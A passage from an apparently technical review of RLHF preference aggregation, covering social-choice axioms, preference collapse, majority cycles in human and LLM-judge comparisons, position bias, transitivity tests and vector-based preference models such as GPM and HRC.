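A beats B 71% of the time. But if nearly every comparison includes C, the rewards depend on how often A and B each beat C, which is 3.2% of the time for A and 3.6% for B, so the reward model ranks B above A. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the KL limit prevents the policy from switching to C, and the policy moves toward B instead. B's average utility is 0.03, compared with 0.19 for A. In a similar example with s = 10, the chosen output is more than 600 times worse than the alternative.

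These are worst cases, and they assume that one person's utility of 1 is worth the same as another's. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether the exponential loss can happen when the compared outputs come from the reference policy. The result is therefore more worrying for trainers who reuse comparisons of other models' outputs than for those who collect comparisons of their own model's outputs.

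Comparisons can lose important information even if nobody disagrees. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers a model that has learned m strategies for answering questions and must decide which to use. It cannot distinguish every question, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them. A perfect judge compares the strategies on every question, without noise and as often as the trainer likes.

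They prove that for any such model and any training algorithm, there are utilities for which the trained model is worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. So even infinite, noiseless comparisons don't guarantee a nearly optimal result.

Suppose a direct answer is worth 1 on two easy questions and 0 on a hard one, while a careful answer is worth 0.9 on all three. The direct strategy wins two of the three comparisons, but its total value is 2.0, compared with 2.7 for the careful strategy. If the model can't tell which question is hard, training on these comparisons pushes it toward the worse strategy. The same problem affects trade-offs between tasks. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that comparisons within each prompt provide no information about how much a gain on one prompt should count against a loss on another.

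Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why preference training has done little for reasoning. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro judge pairs of correct answers to 50 maths and reasoning questions. Only one answer in each pair included backtracking to check or revise earlier steps, and the model chose the other answer in a substantial majority of cases. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because preferring the shorter of two correct answers is reasonable and the experiment did not measure whether training on these choices makes a model worse at reasoning.

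The theorem guarantees only that each algorithm has some bad case, and a few ratings can remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss below a constant factor if judges also give numerical ratings. The number of ratings need only grow with the square of log m. This is a stronger reason to collect ratings than the small advantage ratings had in the translation experiments.

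### Groups that pairs cannot identify

A trainer who knew which groups of people disagreed could try to serve each one, but anonymous pairwise comparisons may not reveal the groups. In one population, half the people rank three summaries A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, as it would if everyone chose at random, so collecting more comparisons would not distinguish these cases.

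Asking each person to rank all three summaries distinguishes these populations, because everyone in the first ranks B in the middle and everyone in the second ranks C in the middle. This is an example of the result by Qin and colleagues from the first section, although rankings of three or more outputs may not always be enough to identify the groups.

The information is lost because the comparisons are anonymous as well as pairwise. If the trainer records which comparisons came from the same person, two pairs per person can be enough to tell the two populations in this example apart. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but prefers C to B in the second. Datasets that keep a code for each judge can therefore contain information that pooled data loses.

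Anonymous choices also don't show whether people disagree or just can't decide. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that no better estimator can fix this, and considers asking each person the same question twice. In the first section's example of a 60% majority, the firmly divided judges would all repeat their answers, while the nearly indifferent ones would do so only 52% of the time. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, though, which would make them look more certain than they are.

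### Preference collapse

Training can also lose minority preferences even when the reward is fitted perfectly. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example in which 51% of people prefer one of two answers. That answer has a slightly higher reward, so a policy that maximises the reward without a KL penalty produces it every time, which they call preference collapse.

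A KL penalty usually prevents complete collapse, but it doesn't make the policy match people's preferences. Training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards, which is 0.41 when 60% of people prefer A. If the reference policy produces both equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy produces A 98% of the time. If β is 1 but the reference policy produces A only 10% of the time and B the other 90%, the trained policy produces A 14% of the time. The trained policy matches the 60% only if β is 1 and the reference policy produces both equally often, or if the distortion from β happens to offset the reference policy's bias.

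Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the average of −log π(y|x), which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more widely. The best policy then produces each output with probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), which gives exactly 60% and 40% here. Since most possible outputs are gibberish, they restrict the bonus to text that resembles natural language.

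This method reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller one. These figures don't measure whether users were more satisfied, because they compare the policy with the reward model rather than with people.

Matching people's preferences isn't always desirable. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and each person receives one answer. A policy that always produces A gives 60% of people their favourite, while a matching policy does so for only 52% on average, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. When the disagreement is about a fact, a matching policy would produce wrong answers by design. Matching makes more sense when someone uses the model to estimate what customers want, as in Xiao and colleagues' example of a restaurant choosing new dishes.

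### Axioms for fitting a reward

Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, judges voting rules by whether they satisfy basic requirements called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward fitting:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some permitted reward puts every pair in the majority's order, the fitted reward does so too.

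When the reward can take any value for each output, a Bradley–Terry fit to equally sampled pairs satisfies the first axiom but, as the 60/40 example shows, not the second. Ge and colleagues prove that the fit can violate both axioms when the reward must be linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the output. Their result also covers a wide range of other convex loss functions.

It may seem impossible for a fitted reward to contradict a unanimous preference. Consider three summaries with these features:

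| Summary | Length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 0 |
| Long | 3 | 1 |

Suppose everyone likes clarity a little, but 60% of people care mainly about getting a longer summary and 40% about getting a shorter one. The longer summary in each pair then wins 60% of the time, and the best-fitting rewards for the short, medium and long summaries are 0, 0.27 and 0.54. The difference in length between the short and long summaries is three times that between the short and medium ones, but the difference in reward is only twice as large. A linear reward can fit these values only by giving length a weight of 0.27 and clarity a weight of −0.27, so it penalizes clarity even though everyone likes it.

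Suppose we add a fourth summary, the same length as the medium one but very slightly clearer. Everyone prefers it to the medium one, but if the difference is small enough, that comparison barely affects the fit, and the new summary gets a lower reward than the medium one.

Real reward models learn their features from the data, so they have more freedom than this example allows. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) suggests that the linear setting is more realistic when a few written principles replace human judges. The failures also come from the usual way of fitting rewards, not from rewards themselves. Ge and colleagues construct a linear rule that satisfies both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a linear programme whose solutions, when they exist, satisfy both axioms and two others.

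A 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues defended ordinary reward fitting. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), it showed that if a single person labels each pair, reward-based training satisfies pairwise majority consistency and puts a Condorcet winner first. With one label per pair, the majority preference is that person's choice. If the labels contain no cycle, a sufficiently flexible reward can score every winner above its loser, and the training loss is lowest when it does.

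This guarantee concerns the recorded labels, which may not reflect the wider population. In the 60/40 example, suppose a different random person labels each pair. A wins both of its comparisons, and so gets the highest reward, 36% of the time. B does so 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% of cases the labels form a cycle. A, the population's favourite, therefore comes first less often than B. A large reward model also generalises across many similar pairs labelled by different people, which may bring back the averaging that favours B.

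### Remedies that keep a reward

Many of these losses come from pooling people who want different things, so one remedy is to fit a separate reward for each group. This is straightforward if the trainer knows the groups. Otherwise the trainer has to infer them, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that alternate between estimating each judge's type and training a policy for each type. These methods need extra information, such as rankings or several linked comparisons from each judge, because anonymous pairs may fit several groupings equally well.

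Giving the reward model information about the user solves more of the problem, because the hidden context becomes an ordinary input. In the 60/40 example, a personalised model could give everyone their first choice, and the college chatbot could mention the Pell Grant only to students who might need it. This seems the best solution when each person gets a separate answer and is willing to share the relevant information. Personalisation can't determine what to put in a single document that everyone will read.

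MaxMin-RLHF trains one policy for everyone and protects the worst-off group by maximising the lowest average reward of any group. The difficulty is deciding which group is worst off. Suppose 60% of people have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other 40% have rewards of 0, 2 and 1. The best policy under this rule produces A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time, which gives both groups an average reward of 1.33.

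But comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to all of the first group's rewards makes the second group always look worse off, so the policy produces only B, while adding 5 to the second group's rewards instead makes the policy produce only A. The trainer has to set a common zero point, such as each group's satisfaction with the reference policy, and comparisons can't show whether that choice is fair. The rule also ignores group size, so a very small group with unusual tastes can determine what everyone gets.

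Another option is to offer several responses and let the user choose. This also removes the main objection to matching preferences. If a policy in the 60/40 example always produces A, a second sample adds nothing and 60% of people get their favourite. If it produces A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, two independent samples include a person's favourite 76% of the time on average. No other mixture of A and B does better with two samples, although with one sample matching did worse than always producing A.

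Cai and Zheng (2026) prove in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that a policy offering k responses can guarantee that, against any single competing response, a user prefers at least one of the k with probability k/(k + 1). This is 50% for one response and 90% for nine, and no method can guarantee more in general. The fraction arises because k + 1 independent samples from the same policy are equally likely to be the user's favourite, so any one of them beats the other k with probability 1/(k + 1). Cai and Zheng choose the policy so that no competing response can beat its k responses with a higher probability.

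Their guarantee requires a new training objective. They show that equilibrium training can collapse to one response, in which case extra samples barely improve on 50%, and reward maximisation can collapse in the same way. Users also have to read all the responses or have another model choose. That model must predict each user's preferences, which again requires learning about individuals from limited data.

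## Measurements of cycles in the choices of people and model judges

No reward function can reproduce a cycle in the majority's choices, so part of the case against reward functions depends on how common cycles are. Researchers have counted cycles in the choices of both people and model judges, which are language models that compare outputs in place of a person. The counts are easy to misread because careless answers create cycles even where the underlying preferences have none.

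### Cycles produced by chance

Judging each of the three pairs in a triple once gives eight possible sets of answers. Two of them are cycles: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the same results reversed. A judge who answers at random therefore produces a cycle in 25% of triples, so a measured rate of 10% is more worrying for a trainer than it first appears.

A judge who has a true ranking but sometimes makes mistakes also produces cycles. The table assumes that Bradley–Terry describes the judge exactly and that the rewards of the three outputs are evenly spaced.

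| Reward gap between neighbours | Cycles with one judgement per pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 24% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.4% |

Cycles are therefore most common among outputs of similar quality, where they matter least. Repeating each comparison removes most cycles, but only if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge compares each pair nine times and the majority answer is used, the rate of cycles for a gap of 1 falls from 13% to 0.6%.

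Noise of this kind also makes the two directions of a cycle equally likely, because under Bradley–Terry the log odds sum to zero around any loop. If far more cycles run one way than the other, random errors around a single reward cannot explain the imbalance.

### Cycles in people's choices

The best-known evidence that an individual's preferences can be intransitive is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the chance rising by 1/24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. Participants saw the chance of winning as a shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out. Tversky expected people to pick the larger prize when they compared neighbours but the better chance when they compared the first and last gambles, which would form a cycle.

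He chose eight of 18 students who had shown this tendency in a trial session and had them compare each pair 20 times. Most of them behaved as he predicted. Because he selected the participants and designed the gambles to produce cycles, the experiment gives little evidence of how common cycles are. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne corrected the statistical test and found that only one of the eight had violated transitivity significantly.

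Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a deeper objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person might have a consistent ranking on every occasion but change it between occasions. Someone who ranks three options ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each would produce the same majority cycle as the three raters in the earlier proof. For three options, a mixture of consistent rankings can explain the choices if and only if

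1 ≤ P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

Every consistent ranking makes one or two of these three statements true, whereas a cycle makes all or none of them true. Under any mixture of consistent rankings, the probabilities of the three statements therefore add up to between 1 and 2. For the three raters, they add up to exactly 2. Probabilities of 90%, 90% and 40% add up to 2.2, so no mixture of rankings could produce them.

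Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences. If the three probabilities were chosen at random, their condition would hold only two-thirds of the time, while a majority cycle would be absent three-quarters of the time.

This is a good defence of people's rationality, but it is weaker as a defence of using a single reward function. If someone's changing rankings produce a majority cycle, no single reward function can reproduce it, even though the person never held a cyclic preference.

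Kenneth May's 1954 paper on intransitivity gives a reason why a person might hold one. He asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X is better than Y on two of the three criteria, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. Seventeen students (27%) chose in a cycle. Random answers would give about the same rate, so the rate alone doesn't rule out chance. But all 17 cycles ran in the direction that results from choosing whichever option is better on more criteria. If each direction were equally likely, the probability of this would be 1 in 131,072.

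Translations and summaries can involve the same conflict, for example between accuracy, fluency and brevity. But May designed the options to be evenly balanced, and most sets of outputs will not be.

A large collection of human judgements may not show how often people's preferences between texts are cyclic. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions, but reports cycle rates only for model judges. One of its main sources consists of preferences inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a later comment with a higher score is treated as better than an earlier one. Because the preferred comment always has the higher score, these inferred preferences cannot form a cycle, even if the voters' own preferences do.

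### Rates for model judges

Cycles are easier to measure in model judges than in people, because a researcher can have a model compare every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges compare answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. The answers came from four sets of three models, some close in quality and others far apart. Each judge compared every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting preference probabilities.

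*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested two Llama models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with several answers to each prompt. It counted cases where A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C. Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on questions with at least three answers. They asked for each judgement three times and kept the majority choice.

| Judge | Material | Intransitive triples | Order of the answers |
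|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0% to 8.5% | Averaged over both |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9% to 22.9% | Averaged over both |
| Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 10.8% | Varied |
| Llama 3 70B | UltraFeedback | 7.6% | Varied |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% | Not stated |
| Llama 4 Scout | Long answers | 12.2% | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Long answers | 15.3% | Not stated |

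These figures are not directly comparable. Xu and colleagues treat any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and count a triple as intransitive if A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. A single reward function can produce that pattern. For example, rewards of 0.16, 0.08 and 0 for A, B and C give probabilities of 52% for A over B, 52% for B over C and 54% for A over C, which count as two ties and a win.

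Without the band for ties, the rates fall to between 0.25% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25% and 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The rates with the band are useful for measuring indecision, which is why the researchers introduced it, but the rates without it are more relevant to whether a reward function can put the judge's choices in order.

Xu and colleagues also propose a "soft" measure of non-transitivity. It uses two of the probabilities in a triple to predict the third under Bradley–Terry, then calculates the divergence between the predicted and observed values. The average was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Because this measures departures from Bradley–Terry, a judge can score above zero even if a single reward function ranks all its choices correctly.

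In the long-answer study, Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if, for instance, B beats both A and C, because the remaining comparison can't complete a cycle. If their percentages leave such triples out of the total, random answers would produce cycles 50% of the time instead of 25%. The paper does not give the number of triples, so the uncertainty in the three rates is unknown.

Judges probably produce some of the cycles by picking a winner between equally good answers. In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. The judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties. When they scored each answer separately, they gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. A judge that picks a winner in such a pair has to use some irrelevant basis, and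 the choice may be arbitrary. If a judge chose at random in 43% of triples and ordered the rest perfectly, 10.8% of all triples would be cycles, which is the rate for the smaller Llama model.

A low cycle rate does not make a judge accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash had three times GPT-4o's cycle rate but agreed with people almost as often (68.3% compared with 69.4%). A judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle. Xu and colleagues suspect that fixed biases like this explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo produced so few true cycles even though it was poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

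### Cycles caused by presentation order

Many model judges favour whichever answer they see first, or whichever they see second. A judge that always picks the first answer produces a cycle every time if the researcher presents A before B, B before C, and C before A. If the order within each pair is random, it produces a cycle 25% of the time. If the researcher averages over both orders, every comparison is a tie, so there are no strict cycles.

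GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to this extreme. For more than 96% of the instructions, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of its three preferences. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but the order still affected its preferences. In the set of three similar models, all three of its preferences stayed the same after the swap for 217 of the 805 instructions. Only one of those 217 triples was intransitive, compared with 67 (11%) of the other 588.

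This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of position. A preference is more likely to stay the same after the swap when one answer is clearly better, and clear differences produce few cycles anyway. Another result suggests that position is not the only cause. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before choosing, the number of instructions with three stable preferences rose to 301, but the number of intransitive triples more than doubled, from 68 to 153. When the judge did not write out its reasoning, a checklist of evaluation criteria reduced the number of intransitive triples slightly, from 68 to 64.

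In the long-answer study, swapping the answers reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7 for Llama 4 Scout, while GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed. The two judges that lost accuracy also had more cycles than GPT-4o. Three judges are too few to establish a pattern, and accuracy is a crude measure of position bias because many choices can flip in opposite directions and cancel out.

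Averaging can also remove cycles between whole models. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models across all the instructions and found no cycle in their average win rates when they had each pair of answers judged in both orders. When they used one judgement per pair, in random order, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. This cycle does not prove that preferences between individual answers were cyclic, as the earlier example of three policies showed.

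### Do more capable models produce fewer cycles?

The newest large comparison, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), suggests that more capable models tend to choose more consistently. It tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model made 900 choices between two questions, drawn from a set of 200 in ten categories, and answered the one it chose. The correlation between a model's score on a capability index and its cycle rate was −0.67.

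The researchers randomised the order of the options but did not average over both orders, so strong position bias could produce cycles directly. Some biases were very large. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1 after the fitted model accounted for the tasks. Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases on average.

Excluding the models with strong position bias weakened the correlation on the questions to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models. A rank correlation, which depends less on extreme values, was −0.43 and no longer statistically significant. On GDPval, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25 and also not significant.

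Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the reason. That is fair for measuring coherence, but less helpful for deciding whether a single reward can work, since a trainer can correct for position by presenting each pair in both orders. The trend makes it plausible that newer judges produce fewer cycles when they compare texts, but the experiment did not test that, because the models were choosing tasks for themselves.

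### Violations that repeated questions do not remove

Averaging and repetition should remove cycles that come from independent noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether any cycles remain. Seven openly available models compared all 1,225 pairs in each of four sets of 50 items. They judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers repeated every comparison with four prompts and with the items in both orders, using random letters as labels.

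The test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. For each triple, ordered by average win rate, the researchers calculated how far the result between A and C fell short of that condition:

max(P(A beats B), P(B beats C)) − P(A beats C), or zero if this is negative

The earlier example of 90%, 90% and 60% has a shortfall of 0.30 but no cycle. Finite samples also produce some shortfalls by chance, so the researchers estimated how large the average shortfall would be if a single ranking and independent noise had generated the answers. They fitted a curve that predicts each win probability from the difference in average win rates and never decreases as that difference grows, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it.

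The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. It also exceeded chance within every fixed combination of prompt and order, at the 5% level or better. Fixing the order does not remove position bias, because a model that favours the first slot will always give the same item in each pair an advantage. The pooled data are less exposed to this bias because they balance the two orders.

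Statistically significant violations can still be small. In the tests with a fixed prompt and order, the typical excess over chance ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. Some triples were still true cycles. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

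Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model has several consistent orderings and uses one of them each time it answers. This is close to what Regenwetter and colleagues suggested for people. If ordering k is used with probability π_k, the overall probability is

P(A beats B) = Σ π_k · [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(θ_k(A) − θ_k(B))]

Here θ_k(A) is A's score in ordering k, and α_k is the probability that the model's choice is random and independent of the scores. Each ordering is a Bradley–Terry model with extra noise, but their mixture can produce a majority cycle.

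The researchers summarise the weights as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. On the car dilemmas, this number was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B and 2.57 for a sample of human choices. An average ranking would hide the disagreement in the human sample, where the largest component, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives instead.

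A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. When comparing city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third of 50 in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main ordering. Denver is the 19th largest American city. About 14% of the triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triples. These errors are systematic, but they reflect gaps in the model's knowledge rather than conflicting preferences.

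In most cases, the mixture also predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and populations. This makes it unlikely that the extra orderings only fit noise, but it does not show that the model switches between them. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could look similar.

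The study's results also suggest that the explanation is incomplete. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture put essentially all its weight on one ordering. The tests within fixed prompts and orders found significant violations in those eight too, so something other than a mixture of orderings must be responsible there. One of the eight was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the violations were among the largest in the study.

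### Testing for the absence of cycles

Most statistical tests of transitivity take it as the null hypothesis and look for evidence against it, so a negative result may mean that the preferences are transitive or that the sample is too small. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead provides a test that can give evidence for transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The null hypothesis is that this condition fails for at least one set of three options, and the test measures whether the data are strong enough to reject it.

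For three outputs, the test considers both directions in which a cycle could run. Each result that contradicts a direction adds evidence against it:

2n · [p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2 − 2p)]

where n is the number of comparisons of the pair and p is the observed share of wins. The test statistic is the smaller of the two totals, and it must exceed 4.23 to rule out a violation at the 5% level.

Suppose that in 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times and A beats C 65 times. The result for A and C contributes 9.1 against a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The other two results contribute 4.0 each, or 8.1 in total, against the reverse cycle. The smaller total, 8.1, is large enough to support transitivity. With the same percentages but only 40 comparisons of each pair, the smaller total would be 3.2, which is inconclusive.

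With more outputs, the test uses the smallest value from any triple, so one doubtful triple prevents a conclusion. Toyoda proves that the threshold stays the same however many outputs there are. In simulations with 3, 10 and 15 outputs, the rate of false conclusions was close to the intended 5% even in the hardest case.

Those results come from simulated data, so they show that the test can work but not how often real preferences pass it. The test also needs the same number of independent comparisons for every pair. Ten outputs with 100 comparisons per pair would require 4,500 judgements for a single input, far more than ordinary reward training collects. Repeating a question to a judge that always gives the same answer would not help, because its answers would not be independent.

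### What filtering removes

Some developers delete cyclic comparisons before training. In 2025, Yan Yu and colleagues proposed ELSPR, a method for cleaning the training data of model judges. It represents the comparisons for a prompt as arrows between answers. If following the arrows from one answer leads back to it, the answers along the way form a cycle, and ELSPR filters out the comparisons that create it. People agreed less often about the discarded comparisons than about the remaining ones. This fits the view that cycles come from ambiguous pairs, but lasting disagreement between groups of people would also lower agreement.

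Position bias explains many of GPT-3.5-Turbo's inconsistencies and probably many of the cycles in the weaker models' choices between tasks. Removing these cycles removes error, but averaging over both orders of the options is better because it also corrects the bias in comparisons that don't form a cycle.

Noise is the most likely explanation for most of the few true cycles that GPT-4-Turbo produced after averaging. These cycles were most common when the three models were of similar quality. Deleting these comparisons loses little information, but treating the answers as tied would preserve the useful fact that they are about equally good.

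Structure best explains the cycles of May's 17 students and many of the violations that persisted across prompts and orders. In these cases, filtering can remove information. If a trainer broke the three raters' cycle by deleting every comparison between A and C, the fitted reward would rank A above C, although two of the three raters prefer C.

A trainer can distinguish these cases by repeating each comparison with the options in both orders, recording who made each judgement, and checking whether the cycles keep the same direction. A persistent cycle may still not be worth preserving. DeepSeek would still rank Denver inconsistently if asked repeatedly, and correcting this requires population figures, which more comparisons or a filter can't supply.

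## Preference models that do not use a single score

A trainer can represent a persistent cycle with a preference model, which predicts the outcome of a comparison without giving each output a single score. Some of these models process both outputs together. Others turn each output into a vector and combine the vectors in a way that allows cycles.

### Reading two outputs together

The simplest design gives a model the input and both outputs in one prompt and has it predict which output is better. A language model can do so without further training, using its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" as the prediction. Developers can also train a network on recorded comparisons. The loss is the same as for a reward model, but the network produces the log-odds directly instead of subtracting one reward from another. The network can return any probability for any pair, so it can represent cyclic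 preferences.

This freedom requires more computation. A reward model scores K outputs in K runs, but a joint predictor needs a run for each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Five outputs make 10 pairs, and 64 make 2,016. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider this a particular obstacle for systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best.

Trained networks can have position bias, as model judges do. Trainers often shuffle the order of the outputs in the training data, but Zhang and colleagues say the predictions remain highly asymmetric. Averaging the predictions over both orders is more reliable, but it doubles the number of runs, to 4,032 for comparing every pair of 64 outputs.

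Suppose the correct log-odds that A is preferred to B are 1, which is a probability of 73%, but the network adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever output comes first. It then gives A a 95% chance when A comes first and 27% when A comes second. Averaging these probabilities gives 61%, which correctly favors A but is too close to 50%. Averaging the log-odds, 3 and −1, gives the correct 73%, but this method is exact only if the bias is equally large in both orders.

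### Outputs as vectors

The General Preference Model (GPM), which Zhang and colleagues propose, avoids both problems. The network reads each output separately, as a reward model does, but returns a vector instead of a single number. In the smallest version, each vector has two coordinates, a and b, and the log-odds that output 1 beats output 2 are

s(1, 2) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

Swapping the two outputs only reverses the sign of the result, a property called skew symmetry, so presentation order has no effect. Comparing 64 outputs takes 64 runs of the network, plus a few multiplications per comparison. The mathematics is older than language models, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to a generalisation of expected utility theory that allows cyclic preferences.

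If both vectors have length 1, the log-odds equal the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first to the second. Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The log-odds of A over B are 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, so A beats B with a probability of 70%. B beats C and C beats A with the same probability. Shortening all three vectors to a length of 0.89 lowers the probability to 67%, which matches the three raters in the earlier proof.

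The same formula can reproduce Bradley–Terry. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the log-odds are r₁ × 1 − 1 × r₂ = r₁ − r₂, the difference between the two rewards. The three translations of the German sentence become (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). These vectors cannot form a cycle because they all point into the upper half of the plane, and the vectors in a cycle have to surround the origin.

Larger versions of GPM add more pairs of coordinates and sum the log-odds from each pair. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough coordinates the model can match any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. For ten outputs, which form 45 pairs, Bradley–Terry has 9 free parameters. GPM has 17 with two coordinates, 30 with four and all 45 with ten, if the vectors can have any length.

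### Why two coordinates are not enough

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that a two-coordinate GPM cannot represent a cycle together with a fourth output that beats all its members. There is a short way to see this. Any three vectors in a plane satisfy

s(B, C) · A + s(C, A) · B + s(A, B) · C = 0

where A, B and C stand for the vectors themselves. If the outputs form a cycle, all three weights are positive. Since s is linear in each vector, the log-odds of a fourth output D must satisfy

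s(B, C) · s(D, A) + s(C, A) · s(D, B) + s(A, B) · s(D, C) = 0

If D beat all three outputs, every term would be positive and the sum could not be zero. The same limit applies to longer cycles, because each contains a cycle of three.

By the same equation, D cannot lose to all three outputs either. So if a two-coordinate model represents a cycle among three good summaries, it cannot also represent people's preference for each of them over gibberish. This is a serious limitation because almost any real set of outputs could include a much worse one.

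Four coordinates solve the problem. The first two can represent the cycle, with D at (0, 0). The other two can act like a reward score, with D at (1, 1) and the others at (0, 1). D then beats each member of the cycle 73% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some cycle that the model cannot represent together with an output that beats all its members. Their proof does not establish this, because it fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, repeating the same two coordinates throughout, and shows only that no winner fits those vectors. A model with at least four coordinates could represent the same cycle in one pair of coordinates and use another pair for the winner.

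### Separating a ranking from a cycle

Their alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model, gives each output both a reward and a vector:

log-odds of 1 over 2 = (r₁ − r₂) + s(1, 2)

Any table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into differences between rewards and a remainder that averages zero for every output. This theorem justifies using Bradley–Terry for the reward differences and GPM for the remainder. Each output's reward is its average log-odds against all the outputs, counting its log-odds against itself as zero.

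In the earlier example, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. This gives A, B and C rewards of 0.87, 0 and −0.87. The table shows how the log-odds split.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Difference in reward | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| B over C | 2.20 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| C over A | −0.41 | −1.74 | 1.33 |

The remainder is a perfect cycle, but the preferences themselves contain no cycle, because A still beats C. A large cyclic part therefore does not mean that majority preferences form a cycle. The split also depends on which outputs are averaged, as Borda scores do.

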